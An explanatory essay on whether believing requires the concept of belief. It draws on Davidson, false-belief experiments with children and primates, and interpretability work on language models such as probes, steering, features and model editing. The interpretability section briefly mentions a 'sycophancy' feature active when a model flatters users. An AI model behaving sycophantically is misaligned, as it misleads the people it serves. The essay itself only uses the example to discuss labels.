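# Does having beliefs require representing them as beliefs? The question for neural networks

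## What is the difference between having a belief and representing one?

To believe something, as philosophers of mind use the word, is to take it to be the case. Most adults believe that they have heads, though few ever think about it. People also have beliefs about beliefs, as when they notice that a friend is mistaken or realise that they were wrong themselves. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that nobody can have beliefs of the ordinary kind without the concept of belief, but many philosophers disagree. The dispute developed around animals and infants, and it now bears on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because researchers who look inside these networks sometimes report finding beliefs.

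An attitude is a stance that a system takes to a content, which is what the attitude is about. If Ana believes that the key is in the chest, the content is the part after "that". She could also hope it, fear it, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and only her stance would change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P": a subject, an attitude and a sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants it. If the key turns out to be in the drawer, Ana's belief was wrong, but her desire that it be in the chest was not, and she can satisfy that desire by moving the key.

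The same distinction applies to machines. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system does not show whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the full content is known, it could be the system's goal, its belief, or something it is only supposing.

A representation is an internal state that stands for something else, as a pattern of brain activity might stand for cats. Representing something requires much less than believing it. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down, away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, such a magnet can represent the direction of safe water. But Dretske denied that the bacteria have full-fledged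 beliefs, because he thought belief requires an integrated set of such systems, partly acquired through learning and ready to guide behaviour.

On the most common account of belief, Ana believes that the key is in the chest if she has a representation with that content that she can draw inferences from and rely on when choosing how to get what she wants. Dispositionalists care less about her internal states and say, roughly, that she believes it if she is disposed to act as though the key is in the chest. Neither account mentions a concept of belief, so anyone who thinks that believers need one needs a further argument.

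A first-order representation is about the world, while a meta-representation is about another representation. Sperber (2000), in *Introduction*, uses the term "meta-representation" broadly, for thoughts and utterances about what people think or say. In the narrower sense that matters here, a meta-representation represents a representation *as* a representation, for example a belief as something that can be false. A camera pointed at a map produces an image of a representation, but it does not represent the map as something that could be inaccurate. Sperber thinks all animals with cognitive capacities can form representations, but that the ability to form meta-representations is extremely rare.

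A concept is a reusable part of thoughts. Someone who can think that dogs are dull and cats are splendid can normally also think that cats are dull and dogs are splendid, and many philosophers explain this by saying that thoughts have parts the thinker can recombine. An attitude-concept is a concept of a kind of attitude, and the main example is the concept of belief. Ana can use it in thoughts about Ben, strangers and herself. A creature has a theory of mind if it can attribute mental states, including false beliefs, and predict behaviour from them. The term comes from the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

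### Ana, Ben and the key

Consider four things that might be true of Ana:

- She believes that the key is in the chest.
- She believes that Ben believes that the key is in the chest.
- She believes that she herself believes that the key is in the chest.
- She reads the word "belief" and understands it.

Her belief about the key is first-order. Her belief about Ben and her belief about herself are meta-representations that use the concept of belief. When she reads the word, the concept is active in her mind, but she attributes no belief to anyone and takes no view about where the key is.

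It seems possible to have the belief about the key without representing it as a belief. *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* starts from the common idea that a cat thinks it is time to be fed, and few people who say such things mean that the cat has beliefs about its beliefs. Humans can also have beliefs they don't notice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other people sometimes recognise a person's attitude before the person does, especially when it would be embarrassing or painful to admit. But the human example shows less, because the person still has the concept of belief and has simply not applied it this time. The cat would be an example of belief without the concept, if cats have beliefs, but Davidson denied that they do.

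Ana can believe that Ben holds a view without sharing it. She may know he is wrong because she moved the key to the drawer herself.

It is harder to say whether someone could believe that she believes something without believing it. Ana might sincerely say that the key is in the chest, and that she believes it is, but walk straight to the drawer whenever she needs to open the door. On the representational account, she may be wrong about what she believes, since she is guided by a representation of the key as being in the drawer. The case is less clear for a dispositionalist, because belief involves dispositions both to assent to a claim and to rely on it, and Ana's conflict.

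Understanding the word "belief" is also distinct from representing beliefs. Ana can understand the word in a crossword clue without ascribing a belief to anyone. Philosophers dispute whether a creature without language could have beliefs about beliefs. Lurz, in *Animal Minds* (1998), argues that this is conceptually possible, against Davidson and Jonathan Bennett, who held that such a creature could not manifest these beliefs. People can also use words for mental states without understanding them. Bogdan, in *Watch Your Metastep*, observes that a child who says "I think" need not understand thought as mental representation.

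### The false-belief task

Psychologists have a standard test for the concept of belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child who has watched all this where Sally will look. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) built on a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner to test whether autistic children have difficulty attributing beliefs. Leslie (1994) reports that children understand the scenario by about the age of four and answer that Sally will look in the basket. Younger children systematically say the box, where the marble actually is.

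The belief has to be false because, if Sally knew where the marble was, the child could predict her search without thinking about her mind. The child knows the marble is in the box and could simply expect Sally to look there. When Sally's belief is false, that method gives the wrong answer. Daniel Dennett, Bennett and Gilbert Harman each made this point in reply to Premack and Woodruff, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) recounts. In Dennett's version, designed for chimpanzees, an experimenter leaves the key to a locker full of bananas in one box, and someone else moves it to a second box while the chimpanzee watches. A chimpanzee that can attribute beliefs should expect the experimenter to go to the first box.

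A related task tests whether children can report their own earlier false belief. The experimenter shows the child an egg carton, the child says there are eggs inside, and the carton turns out to hold a pen. The experimenter then asks what the child thought was in it at the start. Before about four, children say "a pen", and say that a friend who has never seen inside would think so too. Rakoczy (2022), a review of how theory of mind develops, reports that children master these tasks at about the same age and that their scores on them are highly correlated. This is some evidence that, at least in humans, people use the same concept for their own beliefs and other people's.

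A child might fail the task just because the story is hard to follow. Debbie Zaitchik's 1990 "false photograph" task helps check for this. Sally photographs the ball in its original place, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where it will be in the picture. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes this as a suitable control because it is just as difficult but does not require thinking about anyone's thoughts.

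Passing a false-belief task may not show that a system has the concept of belief. Sperber reports that researchers have treated attributing false beliefs as sufficient, but not necessary, proof of basic meta-representation. However, simple artificial neural networks have passed some nonverbal versions of the task, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as a reason to doubt that passing requires the concept of belief. Great apes have done fairly well on an eye-tracking version, tending to look towards where a misinformed person would search. That design follows earlier work on infants, and several of the infant findings have failed to replicate.

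Bogdan goes further and denies that even ordinary four-year-olds meta-represent. On his account, the child tracks a relation between Sally and a thing in a place, and registers that this relation is out of date. Sally is "on old target". The child need not consider how Sally represents the marble, or think of her as having an attitude to a proposition. Bogdan calls this competence "metaintentional" and reserves "metarepresentational" for a later one. His main evidence is that children pass the Sally and Anne task years before they can handle thoughts like "Sam believes that Lucy believes...", even though they already have the grammar for such sentences. He also says that children are around seven when they begin to see that a person can believe something about an object under one description and not under another.

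Rakoczy's review counts against that last date. In one task, a puppet or person sees a pen go into one box, then hears a rattle being moved to a second box, without knowing that the pen and the rattle are the same object. From about four, children correctly say that this character will look for the pen in the first box. This apparently requires them to attend to *how* the character represents the object, which Bogdan thought they could not yet do. Bogdan's logical point still holds. The basic Sally and Anne task does not test for sensitivity to how Sally represents the marble, so a system could pass it without a full concept of belief.

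### Looking inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It processes the text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. Chalmers uses 10,000 as a round figure for the length of this list in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Activations change with every input, but the network's weights, the connection strengths it learned in training, stay fixed while it runs. If a network has beliefs, Chalmers would look for its active judgements in the activations and for its standing beliefs (the kind a person keeps while asleep) in the weights.

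Researchers treat the list of activations as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line through this space along which some property of the input or output varies. For example, a layer with only three activations might have the values (2, 5, 1) on some input. To find how far this vector lies along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, researchers would multiply the matching numbers and add the results: 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If this score is reliably high when the text places a key in a chest and low otherwise, the direction tracks that property.

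A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property off a network's activations. The simplest kind uses a direction and a cut-off that separate examples with the property from those without it. Chalmers describes work from 2021 by Belinda Li and colleagues, who studied a network that had processed short texts about a miniature world, with sentences such as "The key is in the chest". They trained probes to detect from its activations whether the chest contained the key. A probe for truth is trained the same way, on true and false statements. When a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not be using it.

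Steering tests whether the network uses a direction. The researcher changes the activations along that direction and watches the output. In the toy example, adding three times the direction to (2, 5, 1) gives (3.8, 5, 3.4), which raises the score from 2 to 5, and the network finishes its computation from the altered numbers. Kenneth Li and colleagues did something similar in 2023 with a network they had trained on the board game Othello. When they changed activations that a probe read as "black tile on e4" to match a white tile there, the network's moves became more appropriate to the altered board. Chalmers considers this stronger evidence than the probe alone that the network represents the board.

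A feature is a direction or unit that researchers find inside a network and then label. Researchers using a probe choose the property in advance, but the usual method of finding features doesn't require this. A second network learns to reconstruct each list of activations using only a few units from a very large set. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest set had 34 million units, about 100 of which were active at a time. A person or, often, another language model then examines what activates each unit and names it. One unit responded mainly to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model constantly produced text about the bridge.

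Such a label can mislead. Another unit, labelled "sycophancy", is active when the model is being sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy. He allows that some features correspond to concepts, others to whole contents or attitudes, and others just to properties of the system. Judging only by its label, a "belief" unit could therefore accompany any of the four things that were true of Ana.

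### The exact question

If every belief required a further belief that one has it, Ana could not believe that the key is in the chest without an endless series of beliefs, each about the one before. A more plausible requirement is that she at least have the concept of belief, which she uses when she thinks about Ben's beliefs, even if she isn't applying it at the moment. The question for neural networks is whether they, or anything else, must meet that requirement to have beliefs.

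If having beliefs requires the concept of belief, then reading the key's location from a network's activations is not enough to show that the network has a belief about it, however accurate the probe and however well steering works. The requirement would also mean that no animal, infant or network without that concept could have beliefs.

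## Why would a believer need the concept of belief?

Davidson accepted this consequence for animals and very young infants. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he allows that it is easy to credit a dog with the belief that a squirrel is up a certain tree, but adds that attributing beliefs to dogs smacks of anthropomorphism. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argues outright that only creatures with a language can think. He takes no position on machines, including on whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they came into being.

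His argument has three steps:

1. A creature that has any attitude, such as a hope, a fear or an intention, also has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.

If all three are true, a creature with any attitude has a language. Davidson takes having a language to mean being able to express many thoughts and interpret the speech and thoughts of others. He admits that people could challenge the argument at several points. The second step matters most for neural networks, because it would apply to a network no matter how well the network handled language.

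### Do all attitudes need beliefs?

Davidson borrows an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog misses this and barks up into the oak. Malcolm thought we would be right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. If Ana had been chasing the cat, the question would have an answer, which could be no if she didn't know how old the tree was. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of the question for the dog.

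Davidson also asks whether the dog can think of the oak as a tree. That seems to require many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No single belief on the list is necessary, but if a creature had none of them, there would be no reason to call its belief a belief about a tree. The same is true of fearing or hoping that the cat went up the tree, or wondering whether it did, so Davidson thinks every attitude needs a background of beliefs.

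The philosopher Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), finds this step plausible. But it doesn't show that a believer needs the concept of belief, because all the background beliefs in the example are about cats and trees. It doesn't show that a believer needs language either. Davidson himself says these considerations suggest only that there can't be *much* thought without language. Roskies adds that even if thoughts and sentences share some special property, such as distinguishing "that oak" from "the oldest tree in sight", thought would need language only if nothing else had that property. Jerry Fodor, for instance, held that thinkers need an internal language of thought, but not one they can speak.

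In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock thinks that such considerations shed light on how far thought requires language, but that animals can still have simple thoughts. He finds the claim that belief requires the concept of belief "uncompelling", although it is the argument Davidson favours.

### The coin in the pocket

Davidson defends that claim with an example of surprise. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. He could not have been surprised without having beliefs, though he could have been startled.

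Davidson reasons that if he believes he has a coin, something might happen that would change his mind. To be surprised, he must also be aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he has come to believe. That awareness is a belief about a belief, since part of what he now believes is that his original belief was false. Davidson is inclined to think that all surprise is like this, but he claims only that nobody could have the general stock of beliefs that any belief requires without being open to *some* surprises of this kind.

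Davidson then connects surprise to truth. He says that much of the point of the concept of belief is that it describes a state that can be correct or incorrect. Someone who realises that she was wrong about the coin understands that whether the coin is there doesn't depend on what she thinks. She has the idea of an objective reality, and Davidson concludes that anyone with the concept of belief has the concept of objective truth.

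The trouble is that a system can change its mind without noticing that it was wrong. Suppose a simple system assigns a probability of 0.9 to there being a coin in the pocket. A sensor finds the pocket empty. The system subtracts its estimate from the observed value (0 − 0.9 = −0.9), lowers the estimate to nearly zero, and starts searching the table. Although −0.9 measures how far off the earlier estimate was, the system need not represent that estimate as something it held, or as false. Everything it represents could be about the coin, the pocket and the table.

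Engineers train language models in a similar way. For each word in the training text, they compute a number, sometimes called "surprisal", that is higher when the model gave the word a lower probability. They then adjust the model's weights to reduce this number. Surprisal is not evidence that the model has the concept of belief.

Human infants also react to mismatches. Roskies describes an experiment, published by Karen Wynn in 1992, with infants as young as five months. Wynn showed them a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Similar experiments with other small numbers, up to three, gave the same pattern. Nonhuman primates tested with this method also react when events violate their expectations. Roskies interprets these reactions as surprise and concludes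 that surprise doesn't require language.

Davidson could answer that the infants are only startled, or at least that looking longer doesn't show that they think "I was wrong". That seems fair, since an infant might expect two toys, see one, and keep looking because the scene doesn't match, just as the system with the sensor goes on to search the table.

But the answer creates a problem for Davidson. If surprise is only a reaction to a mismatch, it is plausible that any believer can be surprised, but surprise doesn't require the concept of belief. If surprise includes the thought that one's earlier belief was false, it does require the concept, but then it isn't clear why every believer must be capable of it. Having a belief implies that one might lose it, but Davidson needs a further reason to think that a creature that can lose a belief must also be able to judge it false.

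Children's performance on the egg-carton task suggests that someone can revise a belief without recognising that it was false. Three-year-olds who see that the carton holds a pen change their minds about what it contains, but typically say they had thought it held a pen from the start. A Davidsonian could say that they briefly noticed the mistake and then forgot it, or that they misunderstood the question. Either explanation may be right, but it would take separate evidence to show it.

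Couto (2022), who defends a sympathetic reading of Davidson, says he seems to drop the appeal to surprise in later papers and rely directly on the concept of belief. On her reconstruction, the main idea is that beliefs are true or false, so a creature can't have them unless it can recognise that its own beliefs might be false. This avoids any dispute about what surprise is, but the gap remains, since a belief can be false even if the believer can't recognise that beliefs can be false.

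### Can a creature be wrong if it can't recognise its mistakes?

A better case for the second step starts from what it is to make a mistake. Murphy's teaching notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate it with the hammer orchid, a flower with a part that looks like a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it. Murphy thinks whether the wasp makes a mistake depends on whether it is trying to mate or trying to produce young, and the wasp has no such distinction. It "just does what it does". If a plant looked like a woman and a man pursued it, we could ask whether he was fooled, knew it was a plant, or was too drunk to care. The man can have a false belief because he could come to see that he had been wrong.

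On this view, an observer can apply a standard of correctness to the wasp, but the standard isn't the wasp's own. Davidson makes the same point about training in a later paper that Couto quotes, where he compares toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. Changing what the dog does doesn't teach it that its earlier behaviour was incorrect. So when people say that the dog "got it wrong", they may be measuring its behaviour against their own expectations. Couto thinks the concept of belief allows an interpreter to distinguish acting for a reason from merely responding to differences in the world, which a snail can do.

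This is a problem for anyone who thinks beliefs are easy to come by, because almost anything can fail by somebody's standard. But solving it may not require the concept of belief. The man who was fooled and the man who didn't care would differ in what else they did. The man who was fooled would probably walk away on learning that it was a plant, and might inspect the next one more carefully. A cat that has pounced on a toy mouse can also lose interest once the toy is in its mouth. Its loss of interest is some reason to say that it took the toy for prey, and doesn't involve a thought about its own belief.

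Davidson would probably say that this only shows how useful it is to describe cats in terms of belief. He compares this to an onlooker who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains one's movements by saying that it wanted to destroy an airplane. The onlooker might have no better explanation, but he would be mistaken. The missile moves as it does because its designers had the desire and beliefs that he attributes to it. Davidson admits that many animals behave far more like humans than missiles do, and that people often have no better way to explain what animals do. A trained network also differs from the missile in that its developers don't choose most of its internal states one by one. So the comparison doesn't show that networks lack beliefs, but it gives us a reason not to infer beliefs just because attributing them helps to predict behaviour.

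### Would the concept require language?

Davidson argues from the concept of belief to language using what he calls triangulation. Someone bolted to the earth, he says, could tell the direction of a distant object but often not its distance. To work out the distance, she would have to look from a second position. Davidson thinks the idea of objective truth similarly depends on a second creature. The two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses, and language lets them compare their responses.

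Murphy's notes illustrate this with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. One day, in poor light, one monkey responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a wrong response. A lone monkey could make the same error and suffer for it, but on Davidson's view it could not think of the response as an error.

Davidson says he doesn't know how to show that sharing a world with others is the only way to arrive at the contrast between belief and truth, but he has no idea of any other way to arrive at it. Roskies makes two objections. The first is that nothing about triangulation seems to require speech, since creatures can interact with each other and with an object without words. The second is that before I can use another creature to discover that there is a world outside my mind, I must already take that creature to be part of that world.

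An example from Donald Weiss, which Davidson discusses, challenges this step more strongly. Arthur is an alien superdog who hatches alone on Earth and has no language and no contact with anyone. He heats a new metal, tries to hammer it, and finds that it is no softer than when it was cold. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Weiss thinks Arthur has reflected on his beliefs. Davidson objects to some of Weiss's vocabulary, but agrees that *if* Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts. But Arthur might only have been thinking about the metal. The thought "this one needs more heat" isn't about a belief, and it would be enough to get him to build the bigger fire.

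Davidson also accepts the converse of the third step, which matters more for language models. He says that linguistic communication is enough to show that a creature grasps the contrast between what is believed and what is the case. So a Davidsonian has to either grant that a chatbot has the concept of belief or deny that its conversations are communication in Davidson's sense, perhaps because it doesn't share a world with the people it talks to.

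### Three readings of "concept of belief"

The argument so far depends heavily on the phrase "concept of belief." Roskies distinguishes three things the phrase might mean and tests the argument on each.

| Reading | What having the concept takes | Do all believers have it? | Does it require language? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | Understanding that someone's representation of the world can be false, as in the false-belief task | No. Two- and three-year-olds have beliefs but fail the standard task | Perhaps, unless infants can pass nonverbal versions |
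| Deflationary | Understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be | Roskies doesn't dispute it | No. Infants and nonhuman primates react to violated expectations |
| Intermediate | Attributing representational states to oneself and others, without everything the robust reading demands | Davidson gives no good argument that they do | Probably not, though the evidence is weaker |

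Roskies thinks Davidson's argument is unsound because it has a false or unsupported premise on each reading of "concept of belief". It looks convincing because people read the phrase differently at different steps. It is plausible that every believer has the concept in the deflationary sense, and that having it in the robust sense takes language. But if the phrase changes meaning between steps, the conclusion doesn't follow.

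Davidson may not have intended the robust reading. Roskies finds no evidence in his papers that he did, and his remarks about surprise and objective truth suggest something closer to the deflationary reading. A commentary published alongside her paper agrees with her overall, and adds that a thinker might well need the concept of belief to recognise a belief of her own as a belief, without needing it to have that belief.

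Roskies is mainly attacking the link between thought and language, and on the deflationary reading she does not challenge the second step, though she makes it very easy to satisfy. She suggests that we might say a child in Wynn's experiment grasps the distinction between belief and reality if he just forms an image of the toys behind the screen, compares it with what he sees, and trusts his eyes over the image. This seems too generous, because the child could be comparing two representations of *toys* without representing either of them as a representation, much as the system with the sensor compares an expected coin with an empty pocket.

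If that comparison counts as having the concept of belief, then any system that corrects its predictions has the concept, and Davidson's requirement rules out very little. If it doesn't, the looking times don't show that the infants have the concept, and we still don't know why a believer would need it.

### Children and other primates

The clearest way to refute the second step would be to find a creature that has beliefs but no concept of belief. Young children are the best candidates. According to Roskies, they usually pass the standard false-belief task about two years after they develop considerable language abilities. In the meantime they say things like "I want the green monkey!" and "I think the ball is under the bed", and they understand what other people say to them. It is hard to deny that a three-year-old who looks under the bed for the ball believes it is there. Roskies also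 mentions that in 2002 Kristin Andrews offered autistic people as another counterexample to Davidson.

A Davidsonian could say that three-year-olds have the concept but the task hides it. Some psychologists think the standard task makes heavy demands on language and on the ability to suppress a tempting answer. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested fifteen-month-olds with a nonverbal task. The infants looked longer when a person's behaviour didn't fit what she should have believed, which suggested that they were tracking her beliefs. Roskies thinks this is the best explanation, but she calls this kind of evidence the least well established that she reviews. She allows that the infants may have been tracking something simpler than belief, and notes that Susan Carey questions some of the research in unpublished work. Several findings about infants and false belief have since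 failed to replicate.

If fifteen-month-olds do understand false belief, then the concept of belief doesn't require much language. Of the two disputed steps, this would count against the third but help the second, because there would no longer be a long period in which children clearly have beliefs but lack the concept. The failed replications weaken that defence of the second step by leaving the Davidsonian with less evidence that three-year-olds have the concept, though they don't show that infants lack it.

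The other option is to deny that young children have beliefs in the full sense. Davidson says in another essay that children start by producing sounds that adults reward, and that at first they aren't aware of the difference between what someone believes and what is the case. He treats this stage as a preliminary to thought. That is reasonable for a child who knows three words, but much less plausible for one who says where the ball is, gives reasons, and argues about whose turn it is. Davidson allows for borderline cases, but having to count most three-year-olds as borderline believers would be a serious drawback of the theory.

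Other primates provide weaker evidence against the second step, because it is less clear that they have beliefs. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues (2000), low-ranking animals approached food near a dominant male only when he couldn't see it. Roskies (2015) reports that monkeys and chimpanzees seem to represent others' goals and to distinguish knowledge from ignorance, but not to account for *false* beliefs. If they have beliefs, they would have them without the robust concept of belief. However, in the eye-tracking study described earlier, great apes tended to look where a misinformed person would search. If those apes attribute false beliefs, they are not examples of belief without the concept, though they would still count against the view that the concept requires language.

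Couto discusses a similar difficulty with vervet monkeys. Young vervets often give the wrong alarm call, and adults appear to correct them. Some philosophers see this as a simple awareness of error. Couto gives the Davidsonian answer that nobody can tell from the behaviour alone whether the adults spot mistakes or the animals simply adjust to one another.

### Does Davidson deny that animals think?

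Couto thinks most readers have misunderstood what Davidson was trying to show. On her reading, he meant that we could never confirm that creatures without language think, not that they don't think. She points out that in *Thought and Talk* he calls what he has outlined a proposal that "we need not accept", and that elsewhere he says explicitly that he isn't arguing that monkeys lack beliefs.

*Rational Animals* is hard to read this way. Davidson's stated thesis there is that a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language, and that to have any attitude at all it must have the concept of a belief. He is modest about whether he has proved this, but the thesis is about whether a creature has thoughts, rather than only whether we could find out. Couto acknowledges a difficulty for her reading. Davidson thinks that even the speech and behaviour of ordinary adults always allow more than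 one interpretation, so if uncertainty about interpretation justified scepticism about animal minds, it would seem to justify scepticism about human minds too. She replies that language brings in standards of correctness that make the attributions to people more than merely useful, but grants that some readers will find this unconvincing.

Whichever reading is right, saying that an animal has a belief can be useful without being true. Couto quotes Roger Fellows, who argued in *Animal Belief* (2000) that even if we predict a cat better by saying it believes there is a mouse in the house, this doesn't support the claim that the cat literally believes it. Fellows also offered new arguments for Davidson's conclusion. Beisecker replied in *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002). He found Davidson's own defence of his premises too compressed to be convincing, was not persuaded by Fellows's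 additions, and doubted the strategy of giving the concept of belief a special significance.

Beisecker's last doubt seems right on the evidence so far. Davidson gives good reasons to think that beliefs come in large, connected groups, and that people attribute them too freely. But he doesn't show that a creature must be able to think of its beliefs *as* beliefs in order to have them.

Even if Davidson's argument worked, it would show only that a believer needs the concept of belief. If Ana hopes that the key is in the chest, then by his first step she has beliefs, and by his second she has the concept of belief. The argument doesn't show that she also needs the concept of hope, and the same is true of wanting, fearing and supposing. Showing that a system needs a separate concept for each attitude it has would require a different argument.

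## What could make a content inside a network a belief and not a desire?

A thermostat holds two temperatures, a reading of 60 degrees from its sensor and a setting of 70 that its owner chose. Chalmers uses the thermostat as an example of a very simple system that plausibly has both a representation and a goal, though it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. The reading and the setting are both numbers, and when the room reaches 70 degrees they are equal. But the reading changes with the room's temperature, while the setting stays at 70 and the furnace runs until the room matches it. If an engineer swapped the wires, the two numbers would exchange roles without changing format.

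Many philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their functional roles, meaning what typically produces them and what they typically cause. On this view, Ana's representation of the key in the chest is a belief if it has one functional role and a desire if it has another.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might contain the same words. If butter is on the shopper's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective writes down butter when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. A belief is like the detective's list because it is supposed to fit the world, and a desire is like the shopper's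 list because the world is supposed to fit it.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire, each of which refers to the other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

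Belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, so an observer has to work out a creature's beliefs and desires together. If Ana walks to the chest, she may want the key and believe it is there, or she may want to avoid the key and believe it is in the drawer.

Beliefs and desires should respond differently to contrary evidence. If Ana believes that the key is in the chest, she should stop believing it when she sees Ben take the key out. If she wants the key to be in the chest, she can go on wanting it after he takes it out, and she may put it back. Researchers could test a network by giving it evidence against a content and checking whether it drops the content or starts acting to make it true. Checking whether the content came from the network's input wouldn't be enough, because a user can give a language model a goal by typing it.

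Chalmers describes an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) that shows what a belief-like role might look like. They edited a middle layer of a language model, GPT-J, so that it tended to say the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower. It used the false location to work out how someone could get what they wanted, which is how people use beliefs. If the same content had played the role of a desire, we would expect the model to suggest ways of moving the tower to Rome. The effect was inconsistent, though. The edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

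Patchy behaviour is a problem for the functional answer, because a functional role has to be fairly stable. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world on all the main theories of representation. But they think beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act. They leave open whether language models have these, and find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. If a model's outputs don't reliably promote any outcome, there may be no fact about whether a content inside it is a belief or a desire, even if the model clearly has that content.

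### Belief boxes

Philosophers often picture functional roles as boxes, an image usually credited to Stephen Schiffer. The image fits well with Fodor's language of thought. Ana believes that the key is in the chest if she has an internal sentence with that meaning in her "belief box", and she wants it to be there if she has the same sentence in her "desire box".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view with an imaginary robot that stores a machine-code sentence meaning that water's chemical formula is H2O. The robot might count as believing this because it retrieves the sentence when relevant, for example when someone asks which elements make up water. The encyclopedia notes that nobody assumes there is a literal box in the head.

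Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich later added a box for pretence, which they called the "Possible World Box". A child who pretends that a stick is a key might turn it in front of a cardboard carton and announce that the carton is unlocked. She uses what she knows about keys to draw a conclusion from the pretence, much as she would from a belief. But when she wants to get into her house, she doesn't take the stick to the front door. On Nichols and Stich's account, the content that the stick is a key is in her Possible World Box, not her belief box or her desire box, and she turns the stick because she has a real desire to behave roughly as someone would in the imagined situation.

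Pretending and supposing therefore share part of belief's role. If researchers check only whether a network draws sensible conclusions from a content, they could mistake a supposition for a belief. This is an obvious risk with language models, because people often ask them to continue stories.

A box is a role rather than a place. A computer can move a file to another part of its disk without changing anything important, as long as the programs that use the file can still find it. Similarly, writing "BELIEF" in front of a stored sentence doesn't change what the sentence does unless some part of the program responds to that word.

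### Three ways to build the difference

A system can give contents different roles by keeping them in separate stores, as the thermostat does. Contents in the belief store guide action as information about the world, and contents in the desire store guide it as goals.

A network could instead keep all its contents together and attach an attitude marker to each, an internal tag that makes the system treat the content as believed, wanted or supposed. The network would then need a way to track which marker goes with which content.

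There might also be no marker that distinguishes beliefs from desires. A simple creature could have one state that tracks where food is and another that drives it to eat, with each wired for only that role. It would act on something like a belief and something like a desire, but it could never come to want what it had believed. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, theories like Stalnaker's imply that even a simple agent trained by reward could have beliefs, if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. Chalmers also thinks that a system can have attitudes without being built around them.

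Belief and desire are harder to distinguish without a marker if the same content can be a belief on Monday and a desire on Tuesday. Something in the network must differ between the two days, or it would behave the same way on both, but the difference needn't be the same for every content. To test for a common marker, researchers could look for a change that turns the belief that the key is in the chest into a desire, then check whether the same method works for contents they hadn't used to find it.

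### A toy example

Suppose a small network represents "the key is in the chest" as c1 = (1, 0) and "the door is open" as c2 = (0, 1). It marks beliefs with b = (1, 0) and desires with d = (0, 1). In situation A, it believes that the key is in the chest and wants the door to be open, so it should fetch the key. In situation B, it believes that the door is open and wants the key to be in the chest, so it should put the key there.

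The simplest way to combine the markers and contents is to add them. In situation A this gives b + c1 + d + c2 = (2, 2). In situation B it gives b + c2 + d + c1, which is also (2, 2). Giving the markers and contents separate coordinates doesn't help. Situation A is then (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) and situation B is (1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0), and both come to (1, 1, 1, 1). The total shows that the network believes something and wants something, and that the key and the door are involved, but not which content goes with which attitude.

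Outer products solve this problem. The outer product of a marker and a content is a grid made by multiplying each number in the marker by each number in the content, with one row for each number in the marker. For b and c1, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0). For d and c2, they are (0, 0) and (0, 1). Adding these two grids gives the identity matrix for situation A, and the same procedure for situation B gives the identity matrix with its rows swapped.

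| | Situation A | Situation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believed | The key is in the chest (c1) | The door is open (c2) |
| Wanted | The door is open (c2) | The key is in the chest (c1) |
| Sum of all four vectors | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Sum of the outer products | Rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

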